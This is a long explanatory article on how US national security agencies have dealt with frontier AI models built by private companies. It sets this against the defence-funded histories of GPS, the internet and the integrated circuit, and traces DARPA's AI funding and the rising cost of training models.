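# How US national security agencies have dealt with frontier AI built outside government

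## The claim that government was absent when frontier AI began

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models in existence at a given time. OpenAI's GPT-3 was one in 2020, but a model of that strength would not be one in 2026. The American companies at the frontier include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. They are sometimes called "frontier labs", a term that the San Mateo Daily Journal's *Trump signs an executive order that invites vetting of top AI models* explains. None of them is a government laboratory or a traditional defence contractor. The US military and intelligence agencies had no comparable models of their own, so they had to go to the companies when they wanted them.

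"General-purpose" is the important part of the definition because armed forces have used AI for decades, but mostly in narrow forms. A program that picks out vehicles in drone footage can do nothing else. A frontier model can summarise a foreign newspaper, write software and look for security holes in other people's software, all without retraining. Jake Sullivan, then President Biden's national security adviser, pointed out in his *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan on AI and National Security* (2024) that general systems cost far more to train and run than the specialised tools that came before them. Training produces a very large file of numbers, the model's weights, and anyone who copies that file has the model.

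### The agencies and their networks

The national security agencies are the Department of Defense, the intelligence agencies, and those parts of other departments that do national security work. The ones that matter most here are:

- The Department of Defense, or the Pentagon, runs the armed forces. The Trump administration calls it the Department of War.
- The National Security Agency (NSA), which belongs to the Department of Defense, intercepts foreign communications and secures US military and classified networks.
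- The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, also within the Department of Defense, analyses satellite and aerial imagery.
- The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) recruits spies abroad and writes analysis for the president.
- The Office of the Director of National Intelligence coordinates the intelligence agencies.
- The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) hunts foreign spies inside the United States, alongside its police work.
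- The Department of Energy's weapons laboratories (Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia) look after the design of the nuclear arsenal and have some of the world's most powerful supercomputers.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a civilian office of the Commerce Department, is related to this group but not part of it. It tests AI models under voluntary agreements with their developers and was called the US AI Safety Institute until 2025. Officials do not always define the group in the same way. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Jake Sullivan on Navigating AI Uncertainty and Managing Competition with China*, a podcast interview recorded after he left office, Sullivan counted Treasury, Commerce and the State Department among the national security agencies that had received White House directives on AI.

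Much of these agencies' work happens on classified networks, which are government computer networks that have no open connection to the public internet and that security officials have approved for secret information. Examples include the Pentagon's SIPRNet, which carries material classified up to secret, and JWICS, which carries top-secret intelligence.

Because classified networks are separated from the internet, an analyst at a classified terminal cannot reach ChatGPT as an ordinary customer does, by connecting to a model in a commercial data centre. Somebody has to install a copy of the model on computers inside the network, and somebody else has to approve the installation. An officer can therefore have a better model on a phone at home than at work.

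### Who makes the claim

Ben Buchanan, a special adviser on AI in the Biden White House, has made the broadest version of the claim that government was absent. In ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, an interview recorded in late 2025, he said that among revolutionary technologies, AI was "probably the first one since the railroad" to come almost entirely from the private sector. Companies may have done the work on nuclear weapons and space, he said, but "the government's cutting the check". He had made a similar argument to Ezra Klein of the New York Times on 4 March 2025, emphasizing the lack of Department of Defense funding.

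Katrina Mulligan of OpenAI has made a more political version of this claim. At a conference run by the Cipher Brief, a national security publication, she called AI the first technological revolution in which the US government "hasn't had a seat at the table from the start". According to ClearanceJobs, a careers site for people with security clearances that reported the remark, she said this matters because officials who were not there find it harder to understand what is happening and how fast they need to move.

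Mulligan speaks for OpenAI, which sells to government and so has a reason to tell government that it is behind. Washington Technology's *AI companies see openings to improve federal, defense operations* (2025) reported that OpenAI announced a government offering on 16 June 2025, with Mulligan as its head of national security, and was pitching its tools to defence customers that same month. Her claim that "You can't get smart about AI if you're not using it" may well be true, but it also helps OpenAI's sales. She also has nearly twenty years' experience at the Department of Defense, the Justice Department and the National Security Council, the White House body that coordinates security policy, according to UCLA School of Law's *Katrina Mulligan '07 on artificial intelligence and the future of national security* (2026).

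The former officials have no model to sell, but they do have policies to defend and promote. In late 2025, Buchanan and Tantum Collins, a former White House colleague, published an essay that calls for a new "grand bargain" between the technology industry and Washington, according to the Foreign Affairs summary. A history in which government arrived late would help make the case for that proposal.

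How much of the claim holds up depends on whose version one takes. Buchanan's comparison with the railroad goes back too far, because private inventors and investors did most of the work on the telephone, electric light and the motor car, which all came later. The railroad itself was not purely private, since Congress gave land and lent money to the companies that built the first transcontinental line.

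Sullivan was more careful in 2024. He confined the comparison to the previous 80 years, roughly since the Second World War, and listed nuclear physics, space, personal computing and the internet as fields that government had helped to shape early on. He also said, in a qualification that the shorter versions leave out, that the Pentagon and other parts of the government had provided much of the money for AI work before 2000, while the private sector had driven the progress of the last decade or so. In the later podcast, the qualification was gone and AI was a technology that government "really had very little to do with", in the words that The Cognitive Revolution chose for its show notes.

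Whether government was absent depends partly on when frontier AI is said to have begun. Early research on thinking machines received plenty of government money, while the large language models of about 2020 received much less. Buchanan told ChinaTalk that people at the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies like to answer the claim by saying they paid for a lot of AI research in the 1980s. He thinks this misses the point, because his concern is how quickly a new model from Google or Anthropic gets into the agencies' daily work, including classified work. That concern is fair, but it is separate from the question of who paid for the research.

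### Paying, knowing and deciding

People can easily slip from a claim about funding to a claim about use because "absent" can mean several things. A government may not have paid for a technology, may not have known what was coming, or may have had no power over what the developers did. Each kind of absence requires quite different evidence. Mulligan's metaphor is ambiguous in the same way, since a person with a seat at the table might be there to listen or might have a vote.

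For this claim, paying means covering the cost of research, development, or the first purchases that sustain a new product. The US government did this for CORONA, the early spy satellite programme that Buchanan admires. Its satellites dropped canisters of film from orbit, and no commercial customer was waiting for them. Companies and their investors paid to train frontier models. Sullivan was rather glad that taxpayers did not have to meet the whole of a bill he called "staggeringly high". An agency that buys access to a finished model also spends money, but as a customer for something that already exists.

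The word "absent" is too strong if it means that officials didn't understand what models could do, and what the next ones would probably do, early enough to act. In 2020 Dario Amodei and other researchers, several of whom later founded Anthropic, published work on "scaling laws", which describe how models improve predictably as developers train them with more computing power. GPT-3 followed that May and confirmed the idea. Buchanan told ChinaTalk that this convinced him and a few others about to join the Biden administration that computing power would be central. Once in the White House, they pressed for controls on exports of advanced chips to China, which the administration imposed in October 2022, the month before ChatGPT came out.

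Only a handful of advisers had worked this out, though, largely from public evidence, and the government as a whole was not well informed. Buchanan admits that in 2021 he could not prove his view to anyone, and senior officials were dealing with COVID, Afghanistan and then Ukraine. Congress was further behind. At the conference where Mulligan spoke, Glenn Gerstell, a former general counsel of the NSA, complained that only ten members of Congress had a background in engineering.

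Officials can also learn little from published research about a model that a company has finished but not released. They need the company's cooperation or a law that requires disclosure. President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 set up classified tests of models' hacking ability but left cooperation voluntary. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) noted that the order did not compel companies to share information about their latest models, even though Anthropic's Mythos had by then exposed alarming weaknesses in computer security.

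Deciding means controlling whether a company builds a model, when it releases the model, and who may use it and for what. OpenAI needed no official's permission to release ChatGPT to the public in November 2022. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2024), a Washington think tank, argued that for frontier models, private companies make most of the decisions about investment, development and even governance. It contrasted this with the Manhattan Project, in which a few government laboratories led the research that produced the atomic bomb, and with the ordinary defence industry, in which a few large firms work for the government as their ultimate client.

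A government can fund a technology, know about it or have power over it without doing all three. For example, the US government was not paying for the frontier models and had no say over their release, but export law already allowed it to forbid American firms to sell the most advanced chips to Chinese customers. The government's role can also change later. In October 2026, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) described the Trump administration's new framework for AI models as a de facto licensing system. The administration had not published the framework, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered. If the description is right, the government was gaining a say over models it had not paid for.

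Early involvement does not guarantee that a government will use a technology well, either. Buchanan's own favourite warning is the tank, which Britain and France invented during the First World War but Germany learned to use best in the Second. The British and French governments had paid for their tanks, knew all about them and decided how many to build, yet they still fell behind. If that history is a guide, government's late arrival in frontier AI cannot by itself explain how well or badly the agencies use the models now.

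### Names and dates

Official names have changed several times in this period. On 29 September 2026 Trump signed an order to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence", and the White House announced an era of "Super Intelligence" in its *Fact Sheet* (2026). Later federal documents are therefore likely to use "SI" where others use "AI". Compton (2026), in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*, also reported that technology executives signed a separate accord at the time.

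The new term soon appeared in the name of a task force, the "Super Intelligence Force", under the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission. According to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026), its members have 120 days, until about the start of February 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on what the federal government's responsibility should be.

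Two presidential memoranda on AI in national security are easy to confuse because their names are similar. Biden issued NSM-25, which FedScoop traced to his executive order of the previous year. *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) covers NSPM-11, which Trump issued.

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | ChinaTalk |
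| October 2023 | Biden signs an executive order on AI | FedScoop |
| May 2024 | US and Chinese officials discuss AI risk in Geneva | Sullivan |
| 24 October 2024 | The White House releases NSM-25 | Sullivan |
| 16 June 2025 | OpenAI announces OpenAI for Government | Washington Technology |
| 21 May 2026 | Planned signing of an AI order, which Trump cancels | San Mateo Daily Journal |
| 2 June 2026 | Trump signs Executive Order 14409 | Axios |
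| 5 June 2026 | Trump replaces NSM-25 with NSPM-11 | DiMolfetta |
| 29 September 2026 | Trump signs the "Super Intelligence" order | Compton |
| 4 October 2026 | Trump announces the Super Intelligence Force | Ruberry |

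## How defence money shaped the internet, the microprocessor and GPS

When people say that frontier AI had an unusual start, they are usually comparing it with the internet, the microchip and GPS. American defence money helped all three, but in different ways. The military designed, funded and ran GPS. For the internet, a Pentagon research agency paid universities and contractors to work out how different kinds of computer could exchange data, and a civilian agency then spread the result. Companies invented the microchip, and the military was mainly a customer, although for a year or two it was almost the only one.

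### GPS

By the early 1970s the Navy had navigation satellites, called Transit, but a ship had to wait for one to pass overhead, and the system was of little use to fast aircraft. The Pentagon wanted a single system that would give any ship, aircraft or soldier an exact position at any moment, without the user sending out a signal that an enemy could pick up. It approved the GPS programme in December 1973 and put the Air Force in charge. Contractors built the satellites, and the first was launched in February 1978.

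Each GPS satellite carries atomic clocks and broadcasts the time and its own position. A receiver works out how long the signal took to arrive and multiplies by the speed of light to get the distance. Three distances are enough to fix a position, and a fourth satellite corrects for errors in the receiver's less accurate clock. An error of a millionth of a second in a satellite's clock makes the distance wrong by 300 metres.

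GPS formally reached initial operation in December 1993. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *GPS in Peace and War* gives the usual figure for its cost, around $10 billion over two decades. The National Research Council's *The Global Positioning System* (1995) explains that this figure covers all planned spending up to 2002, including money not yet spent. Between 1974 and 1994 the armed services also spent about $1.4 billion on receivers and other user equipment.

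GPS was intended for civilian as well as military use from early on. In 1983, after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed off course, President Reagan promised that GPS would be free for civilian use once it was ready. The satellites broadcast a coarse signal for everyone and a precise one that the military could encrypt. Tests showed that the coarse signal was much more accurate than its designers had expected, and the Pentagon worried that an enemy could use it to aim missiles.

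From 1990 the Pentagon deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal, a practice called Selective Availability. Operators added small, irregular errors to the signal's timing, and only military receivers had the key to remove them. In 1996 the Los Angeles Times' *Military Satellite System Vital to U.S. Economy, Study Says* gave civilian accuracy as within 100 metres, which was good enough for a hiker but not for landing an aircraft in fog.

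Selective Availability had problems from the start. During the 1991 Gulf War, American forces ran short of military receivers and bought thousands of civilian ones, so the Pentagon had to switch the errors off. Civilian engineers also found a way to correct the errors by placing a receiver at a known position, where it could measure the error and radio a correction to other receivers nearby. Another government agency, the Coast Guard, set up such a service for ships to correct the errors the Pentagon was adding.

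By then civilian users had considerable political influence. *A Policy Direction for the Global Positioning System* (Pace, Frost and colleagues, 1995), a summary of research by the RAND research institute, described how GPS had spread from military navigation to air traffic control and the internet. The Los Angeles Times reported a forecast that it would be a $9 billion American industry by the end of the decade. RAND told the government to prepare for attacks by GPS-guided missiles but judged the threat manageable. President Clinton decided in 1996 to phase out Selective Availability and ended it on 1 May 2000.

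### The internet

The Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later DARPA) is the part of the Pentagon that pays for risky long-term research. In the 1960s its computing office funded much of the early work on AI. The research groups it supported each wanted their own expensive computer, which Robert Taylor, who took over the office in 1966, thought wasteful. He proposed a network that would let researchers at one site use a computer at another.

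*Funding a Revolution* (1999), the National Research Council's history of federal support for computing, describes that need as the reason for the ARPANET. ARPA did not build the network to survive a nuclear war, as is popularly believed. That myth probably comes from the work of Paul Baran at RAND, who had separately studied how a network could survive a nuclear war and proposed one with no central point of control.

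Baran was one of several people who worked on packet switching, the technique that the ARPANET used. A telephone call ties up a line from start to finish, which suits people but wastes capacity when computers send data in short bursts. In a packet-switched network, the sending computer cuts a message into small pieces and labels each one with its destination. Computers at the junctions send each piece on by whichever route is working and not too busy, and the receiving computer puts the message back together. Taylor recalled that in 1967 some engineers at Bell Laboratories, the research arm of the telephone company AT&T, told him flatly that packet switching would not work.

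IBM and Control Data, two of the leading computer makers, chose not to bid for the contract. ARPA gave it in December 1968 to Bolt, Beranek and Newman (BBN), a firm in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The first node started up at the University of California, Los Angeles in September 1969, and three more in California and Utah soon followed. By 1975 there were nearly 100. Researchers shared computers a little, but they really took to email, which Ray Tomlinson of BBN had got working across the network in 1972.

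ARPA had meanwhile paid for other networks that ran over radio and satellite links. These differed in speed, delay and error rate, so a computer on one could not send data directly to a computer on another. In 1973 Robert Kahn and Vinton Cerf designed a set of rules, TCP/IP, to join them. The rules gave every computer an address in a common format and every packet a common layout, so any network could carry packets for any other. They also let the computers at either end detect missing packets and resend them. Teams at Stanford, BBN and University College London turned the design into working software under ARPA contracts. ARPA also paid the University of California, Berkeley to work on a version of the Unix operating system with networking built in, and researchers elsewhere quickly adopted it.

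Only ARPA's contractors could use the ARPANET, though, and ARPA did not want to run a service for everybody else. The National Science Foundation (NSF), a civilian agency that pays for university research, took on that job. In 1980 it began planning a network open to all computer science researchers. A few years later it started a much larger one, NSFNET, to connect its supercomputer centres. Dennis Jennings, the Irish network manager hired to oversee NSFNET, chose TCP/IP for it.

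Universities on NSFNET connected to regional networks, which connected to a national backbone. The NSF gave the regional networks start-up money but expected private companies to take over the running costs once there were enough users. A consortium that included IBM and the telephone company MCI added a privately owned backbone for commercial traffic in 1991, and the last restrictions on commercial use ended in April 1995.

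The Pentagon paid for the foundations of the internet, but most of what an ordinary user saw in 1995 came from elsewhere. Tim Berners-Lee and Robert Cailliau created the World Wide Web at CERN, a physics laboratory in Geneva funded by European governments. Mosaic, the browser that made the Web popular, came from an NSF-funded centre in 1993. Xerox also developed Ethernet, which connects the computers within a building, without direct government funding.

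### Integrated circuits

An integrated circuit, or microchip, holds many transistors and other electronic parts on one piece of material, usually silicon. Before microchips, workers made each part separately and wired them together. Every part and every joint could fail, and military equipment had more of them each year. The number of active components in a bomber rose twelvefold between the B-17 of the Second World War and the B-58 of the 1950s, according to *Integrated Circuits Come of Age*, an Air Force Systems Command account from about 1965. Complex equipment sometimes ran for only minutes between failures. The Air Force wanted devices at least ten times more reliable than existing ones.

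The services spent heavily on finding a solution, but they backed the wrong designs, and the integrated circuit fitted none of their programmes. The Army's programme of stacked modules alone cost $26 million, according to *Anteing Up* (Slomovic, 1988), a RAND paper on government and microelectronics. The Navy tried circuits made from thin films, and the Air Force tried "molecular electronics", in which one block of material would perform the function of a whole circuit without reproducing its individual parts.

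Jack Kilby of Texas Instruments demonstrated the first integrated circuit in 1958, with company money. The following year, Robert Noyce of Fairchild Semiconductor worked out how to mass-produce such circuits using a process that Fairchild had developed for transistors. The Air Force then gave Texas Instruments a $1.15 million contract to design and make silicon circuits. To demonstrate the circuits, the company built two equivalent computers under Air Force sponsorship. One had 9,000 separate components and the other had 587 integrated circuits, according to War on the Rocks, a defence publication.

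Commercial buyers were still not interested in integrated circuits. IBM, the largest private customer of every major chip firm in 1960, decided against using them in its new System/360 computers. Two government decisions in 1962 created the market. NASA, the civilian space agency, chose integrated circuits for the computer that would guide the Apollo spacecraft to the Moon, and the Air Force chose them for the guidance system of the Minuteman II nuclear missile. Both needed small, light and very reliable equipment, and could pay a great deal for it.

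| Year | All US shipments of integrated circuits ($ million) | Government purchases ($ million) | Government share | Example of a price per chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | 4 | 4 | 100% | $29.10 (MIT, for Apollo) |
| 1963 | 16 | 15 | 94% | $15 (MIT, for Apollo) |
| 1964 | 41 | 35 | 85% | – |
| 1965 | 79 | 57 | 72% | $0.99 (a simple Fairchild chip) |
| 1966 | 148 | 78 | 53% | – |
| 1967 | 228 | 98 | 43% | – |
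| 1968 | 312 | 115 | 37% | – |
| 1969 | 413 | about 149 | 36% | $1.58 (MIT, for Apollo) |

Slomovic gives the sales and shares up to 1968, using the economist John Tilton's estimates of the government's share for the first three years. The 1969 row comes from Mowery (2011) in *Federal Policy and the Development of Semiconductors, Computer Hardware, and Computer Software*. Mowery also gives an estimate for 1965 of 55 per cent rather than 72, so the exact shares are uncertain, but both estimates show the same steep fall.

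The prices are for different chips and different buyers, so they show only the general direction. MIT, which designed the Apollo computer, first ordered 64 chips from Texas Instruments at $1,000 each. Texas Instruments was making them by hand, while Fairchild could deliver from stock within days. On 25 April 1962 Fairchild took an order for 200 at $29.10 each, according to EEJournal, an electronics magazine. The $15 and $1.58 prices come from an account of the Apollo purchases on the website Whitridge. The 99-cent chip appears in the 1965 price list discussed alongside Electronics World's *Integrated Circuit Industry* (1965), which forecast that the average price would fall from $20 in 1963 to $1 in 1970.

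NASA's chips cost more than the simplest commercial ones partly because MIT tested them so strictly. It ran about a dozen tests, and if one chip in a batch of 1,000 failed any of them, the whole batch went back to the manufacturer.

### How the orders lowered the price

Most early chips were faulty. A factory processes a whole wafer of silicon at once, cuts it into chips and throws away the ones that do not work. Slomovic gives typical figures from the 1970s, when about 9 per cent of the chips of a new design survived production, compared with 26 per cent for an established one. A wafer with room for 300 chips would therefore yield about 27 good ones at first and 78 later. Processing the wafer costs much the same either way, so each good chip becomes far cheaper. Engineers learn to raise the yield mostly by making more chips and finding out what went wrong.

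Tilton estimated that the cost of these early devices fell by 20 to 30 per cent each time the total number ever made doubled. If the fall is 25 per cent, ten doublings cut the cost to 0.75¹⁰, or about 0.056, of its original level. The price MIT paid fell from $29.10 to $1.58, or to about an eighteenth, which would therefore take about ten doublings, or about a thousand times as many chips. This is only a rough estimate of how much production had to grow, because prices include profit and the chips of 1969 could do more than those of 1962.

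The missile and space programmes bought the chips during the first few doublings, when they were still expensive and commercial customers could use ordinary transistors instead. Fairchild shipped about 100,000 chips for Apollo in 1964 alone, according to FedTech's *How Government Helped Spur Microchip Industry* (2018). By 1965 Minuteman had overtaken Apollo as the largest buyer, the Computer History Museum notes. This makes FedTech's claim that NASA was buying 60 per cent of American integrated circuits by the mid-1960s hard to accept for 1965. If Apollo made up most of that 60 per cent, Minuteman's share would have been even larger than Apollo's, and the two together would have exceeded the whole market.

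Large orders also made it safer for a company to build a factory. The government paid in instalments as work progressed, so firms did not have to wait until delivery. It also required a "second source", another company that could make an identical chip if the first failed to deliver, so rivals had to share designs and some of their manufacturing methods. Mowery thinks this spread knowledge through the industry and helped new firms enter it.

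Commercial purchases of integrated circuits grew quickly once prices had fallen. They rose from about $22 million in 1965 to $197 million in 1968, based on the figures in the table. Government purchases doubled over the same three years, but the government's share of the market halved.

### The microprocessor

A microprocessor puts the central part of a computer on a single chip, which can do different jobs depending on its software. Intel's 4004, which went on sale in November 1971, was the first on the open market. It began with a commercial order rather than a military one. In 1969 Busicom, a Japanese calculator maker, asked Intel for a set of chips that would each do one part of a calculator's work. Ted Hoff of Intel thought the design too complicated and proposed a small general-purpose processor that would follow instructions stored in a separate memory chip.

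Federico Faggin led the detailed design of the 4004 at Intel, with help from Masatoshi Shima of Busicom. Busicom at first had exclusive rights to the chip, but agreed to let Intel sell it to other customers in exchange for lower prices, which Busicom needed. No defence agency ordered the 4004 or paid for its development. By 1971 the government was buying only 13 per cent of all American semiconductors, according to Slomovic's figures.

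Defence money had still helped Intel indirectly. Noyce co-founded the company in 1968 after leaving Fairchild, where he had run the business that sold chips to the Apollo programme. Intel could hire engineers who had learned their trade in an industry that government orders had helped to build. The Pentagon funded the early market for integrated circuits, and the microprocessor came out of the commercial market that followed.

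The Navy has a rival claim to the first microprocessor, because engineers working on its F-14 fighter finished a set of processor chips in 1970, before the 4004 went on sale. Specialists disagree about whether a processor spread over several chips counts as a microprocessor. The Navy kept the design secret until 1998, so it could not have influenced commercial engineers as the 4004 did.

### Whether the military was necessary

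In his 2006 book *Is War Necessary for Economic Growth?*, the economist Vernon Ruttan argued that military research and purchasing had been a major source of general-purpose technologies, including computers and the internet, and that several would have arrived much later without them. Air Force Systems Command went further, attributing the "birth and explosive growth" of integrated circuits to wise Pentagon policy and the command's own dynamic management, with a spirited response from industry.

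The weak part of that claim is that defence money gave birth to the semiconductor industry. Slomovic quotes a 1977 MIT study which found that "substantially none of the major innovations in semiconductors" came directly from defence-sponsored projects. Bell Laboratories had invented the transistor to improve the telephone network. A CNAS report on semiconductors concludes that the government played only a supporting role and that the main innovations and firms came from the private sector.

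However, a company can spend its own money on an invention because it expects the military to buy it. Mowery compares the prospect of large defence contracts to a prize. Texas Instruments paid for most of Kilby's work itself, but it knew what the services wanted. Slomovic suggests that the company had only the military in mind, while Mowery says it saw the commercial possibilities from the beginning. Either way, looking only at who paid for the research misses much of the military's influence. *An Existential Entrepreneur*, a business history of microcircuits up to 1965, gives more weight to the military's role in creating a market, as a customer with growing demand and little concern about price.

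In Britain, the idea of an integrated circuit was not enough to start an industry. G.W.A. Dummer, who worked at a British radar research establishment, described the idea in 1952, six years before Kilby built one. But Britain was cutting back its missile and space programmes just as the United States was expanding its own. Mowery cites the economist Franco Malerba, who found that British and other European support was smaller than American support, went more often to government and university laboratories, and was less connected with products.

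Japan built a strong chip industry without a large military customer. By the 1980s its firms had overtaken American ones in memory chips, with government help aimed at commercial exports. But Employ America, a think tank that favours an active industrial policy, points out that Japan had a ready market, while the United States had needed to create one. Japan's success is therefore weak evidence of how quickly the first integrated circuits would have found buyers without Minuteman and Apollo.

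Slomovic guesses that the industry would probably have appeared anyway, perhaps a few years later, because telephone exchanges and large computers would eventually have needed smaller and more reliable circuits. That seems reasonable for chips, but a delay of a few years could have mattered a lot to the companies involved and to the American lead over other countries.

The case for public money looks stronger for the internet, at least for the open network that emerged. There were plenty of private networks. By the late 1980s IBM's networking business had annual revenue of several billion dollars, and CompuServe, an online service for paying customers, had a worldwide network. These firms had little reason to adopt a system that let their customers connect easily to everybody else's. The National Research Council's history of computing describes the internet's success as the victory of an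 open system over proprietary ones. Without ARPA and the NSF, computer networks would surely still have existed, but they might have stayed separate for much longer.

Of the three, GPS is the hardest to imagine as a private project. A company would have had to spend billions of dollars on satellites before it had a service to sell, and anyone with a receiver can use an open signal without paying. These are reasons for a government to build the system, but not necessarily for a defence ministry to do it. The European Union later built its own system, Galileo, under civilian control.

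### What the government gained

The Pentagon had more control over GPS than over the internet or the microprocessor because it owned the satellites. Its engineers knew exactly how accurate the system was before anyone outside did. They included an encrypted military signal in the design, and the president, or the defence secretary acting with the president's approval, had final authority over the system. The government could therefore decide when civilians got the service and how good it would be. Even so, civilian engineers had found ways to reduce the effect of Selective Availability, the deliberate degrading of the civilian signal, years before President Clinton ended it.

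ARPA learned about networking by staying close to the researchers it funded. Its programme managers usually came from universities for about two years and often helped direct the research. They met the leading researchers regularly and knew what was working long before it became a product. ARPA also controlled who connected to the ARPANET. It had much less say over how others used the ideas, because Kahn and Cerf presented TCP/IP at an international meeting in England in 1973 and anyone could build a network that used it. Security was not a priority in the early design. In 1983 the Pentagon moved its operational users to a separate network, MILNET, partly to keep them apart from the researchers.

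The military used its chip contracts to require parts that would survive heat, vibration and radiation, and its engineers saw test results and production problems that ordinary customers did not. But it could not decide whether a company announced an invention made with private money. Bell Laboratories worried that the Pentagon would classify the transistor, so it told the armed services about it only a week or so before the public announcement in 1948. The officers who saw the transistor did not ask for secrecy.

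The military lost influence over the chip industry as its share of chip purchases fell. By the late 1970s the chips in weapons were often behind those in commercial products. The Pentagon responded with a programme to develop very fast military chips. Its initial budget was about $200 million, but it eventually cost nearly $900 million. The Pentagon restricted what participants could publish, export or sell, for fear that the Soviet Union would copy the technology. Intel refused to take part and developed advanced chips with its own money. By the mid-1980s the military accounted for only about 7 per cent of American chip sales, so a company like Intel could afford to do without military contracts.

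## Why frontier models were built with private money

The American armed forces had been paying for AI research for more than 60 years when OpenAI released ChatGPT. They supported the first university AI laboratories, some of the early work on neural networks, and a great deal of research on speech and translation. All of this contributed something to frontier models, but no defence agency paid to train one. Companies already had the money, computers and customers, so they needed much less from the government than chip makers had in 1962.

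### Sixty years of defence-funded AI

ARPA, the Pentagon agency that funded the ARPANET, gave MIT about $2.2 million in 1963 for a computing project that included Marvin Minsky's AI group. It continued to give MIT about $3 million a year into the 1970s. It also funded John McCarthy's laboratory at Stanford and Allen Newell and Herbert Simon's group at what is now Carnegie Mellon University. Most of these researchers tried to write explicit rules for intelligent behaviour, for example in programs that proved theorems or planned a robot's route around a room.

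ARPA became less patient after 1969, when Congress told the Pentagon to fund only research with a direct military purpose. From 1971 to 1976 it spent about $15 million developing programs that could understand speech. The most successful, Carnegie Mellon's Harpy, had a vocabulary of about 1,000 words but processed speech far more slowly than people talk. The agency did not fund a second phase.

The agency, by then called DARPA, tried again with the Strategic Computing Initiative, which ran from 1983 to 1993 and cost about $1 billion. Japan had just announced a national programme to build intelligent computers. DARPA promised that the funding would produce three military demonstrations: a driverless land vehicle, an electronic assistant for fighter pilots, and a system to help naval commanders manage a battle. The initiative relied heavily on expert systems, which apply hundreds or thousands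 of rules collected from human specialists. These did well on narrow subjects but failed when a situation fell outside their rules. From 1987 DARPA cut back its AI work and put more of the money into faster computers.

The initiative did not produce general machine intelligence, but the armed forces got some useful software from this period. During the Gulf War of 1991, they used a DARPA-funded program called DART to plan the movement of troops and supplies. DARPA officials later said that DART alone had repaid the agency's 30 years of spending on AI.

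DARPA's work on language had more influence on later AI. From the late 1980s, its managers gave competing teams the same collection of recordings or texts, and a government standards laboratory scored every team's system on the same unseen test. Systems that learned statistical patterns from examples soon beat systems with hand-written rules. In 1992, DARPA helped start the Linguistic Data Consortium, which still distributes such collections to researchers. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, DARPA funded programs to transcribe and translate Arabic and Chinese broadcasts.

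In September 2018 DARPA announced "AI Next", a campaign worth more than $2 billion over several years. The agency divided the history of AI into waves, with hand-written rules in the first and statistical learning in the second. AI Next was meant to start a third, in which machines would understand context and explain their reasoning. OpenAI had released its first GPT model three months earlier, and over the next few years statistical learning, the wave DARPA wanted to move beyond, advanced much further.

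### How much of this went into today's models

A frontier model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on numbers called weights. During training, the computer compares the network's output with the right answer and changes the weights slightly to reduce the error. The Office of Naval Research paid for one of the earliest neural networks, Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron, in the late 1950s. The office also helped pay for the 1986 paper by David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams that popularised backpropagation, the method developers still use to calculate how to change each weight.

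Defence support for neural networks was patchy after that. Hinton disliked taking military money and moved to Canada in 1987, where public research bodies supported the field while it was unfashionable. DARPA ran a small deep learning programme from about 2009, which funded Yann LeCun at New York University among others. But the breakthrough that convinced most of the field came from Hinton's group in Toronto in 2012, when a network trained on two Nvidia gaming cards won a competition to identify objects in photographs.

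Frontier models also depend on technology developed for those gaming cards. Graphics chips do thousands of simple calculations at once, which suits both games and neural networks. DARPA and the Department of Energy helped fund Brook, a Stanford project that let scientists program graphics chips for general calculation. Nvidia then hired Brook's lead developer, Ian Buck, and funded its own system, CUDA, released in 2007. Gamers bought most of the chips, so this commercial market did not depend on the military either.

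Google developed the transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models, and described it in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). A transformer calculates how much each word in a passage should affect the interpretation of every other word. It does this for all the words at once, so developers can split the training across many chips. Google paid for the work, but the researchers showed the value of their design with BLEU, a measure that IBM had developed in 2002 with DARPA's support. BLEU compares a machine's wording with that of human translators, and the transformer scored 28.4 for translation from English to German.

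Defence money helped fund the basic method and the tests that showed researchers what worked, while companies paid for the chips, the transformer and the training. A dollar total would be hard to calculate because many of the people involved had several sources of support over their careers.

### The Pentagon's smaller share of research

In 1960 the Pentagon could shape a whole field of technology with its research budget. In *The Global Research and Development Landscape*, a report for Congress, Sargent and Gallo (2021) calculated how much that had changed by 2019.

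| Share of research and development spending | 1960 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| United States, as a share of the world | 69% | 30% |
| Federal government, as a share of the United States | 65% | 21% |
| Defence, as a share of the federal government | 81% | 49% |
| US defence, as a share of the world | 36% | 3.1% |

The last row is the product of the other three. For 1960, 0.69 × 0.65 × 0.81 is about 0.36, and for 2019, 0.30 × 0.21 × 0.49 is about 0.031. Sargent and Gallo attribute the decline mainly to faster growth in other countries. By these figures, American business contributed more, since the federal share of US research fell to about a third of its 1960 level while the US share of world research fell to a little under half.

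Federal research spending more than doubled after inflation over the period, but business spending grew to more than 15 times its 1960 level. Defence's share of the federal total fell partly because official definitions changed. War on the Rocks attributes the fall more to growth in civilian research, especially medicine, than to any cuts in Pentagon research.

The gap has continued to widen. NCSES, the federal office that compiles research statistics, estimates in *U.S. R&D Totaled $937 Billion in 2023* that business funded about 75 per cent of American research and development in 2024 and the federal government about 19 per cent. The government is still the largest funder of basic research, with 40.6 per cent of the total, according to *Washington Update*, a newsletter from FASEB, a federation of biology societies. A new idea like backpropagation is likely to begin in basic research, but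 training a large model is mostly development, which companies dominate.

### The rising cost of training

Early language models were cheap enough for a university department to build. The best-known cost figures are for OpenAI's models, and *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, 2026) collects estimates for four of them.

| Model | Year | Estimated training cost | Increase on the model before |
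|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | $43,000 | – |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | $4–5 million | about 100 times |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | $60–100 million | 12 to 25 times |
| GPT-4.5 | 2025 | about $500 million | 5 to 8 times |

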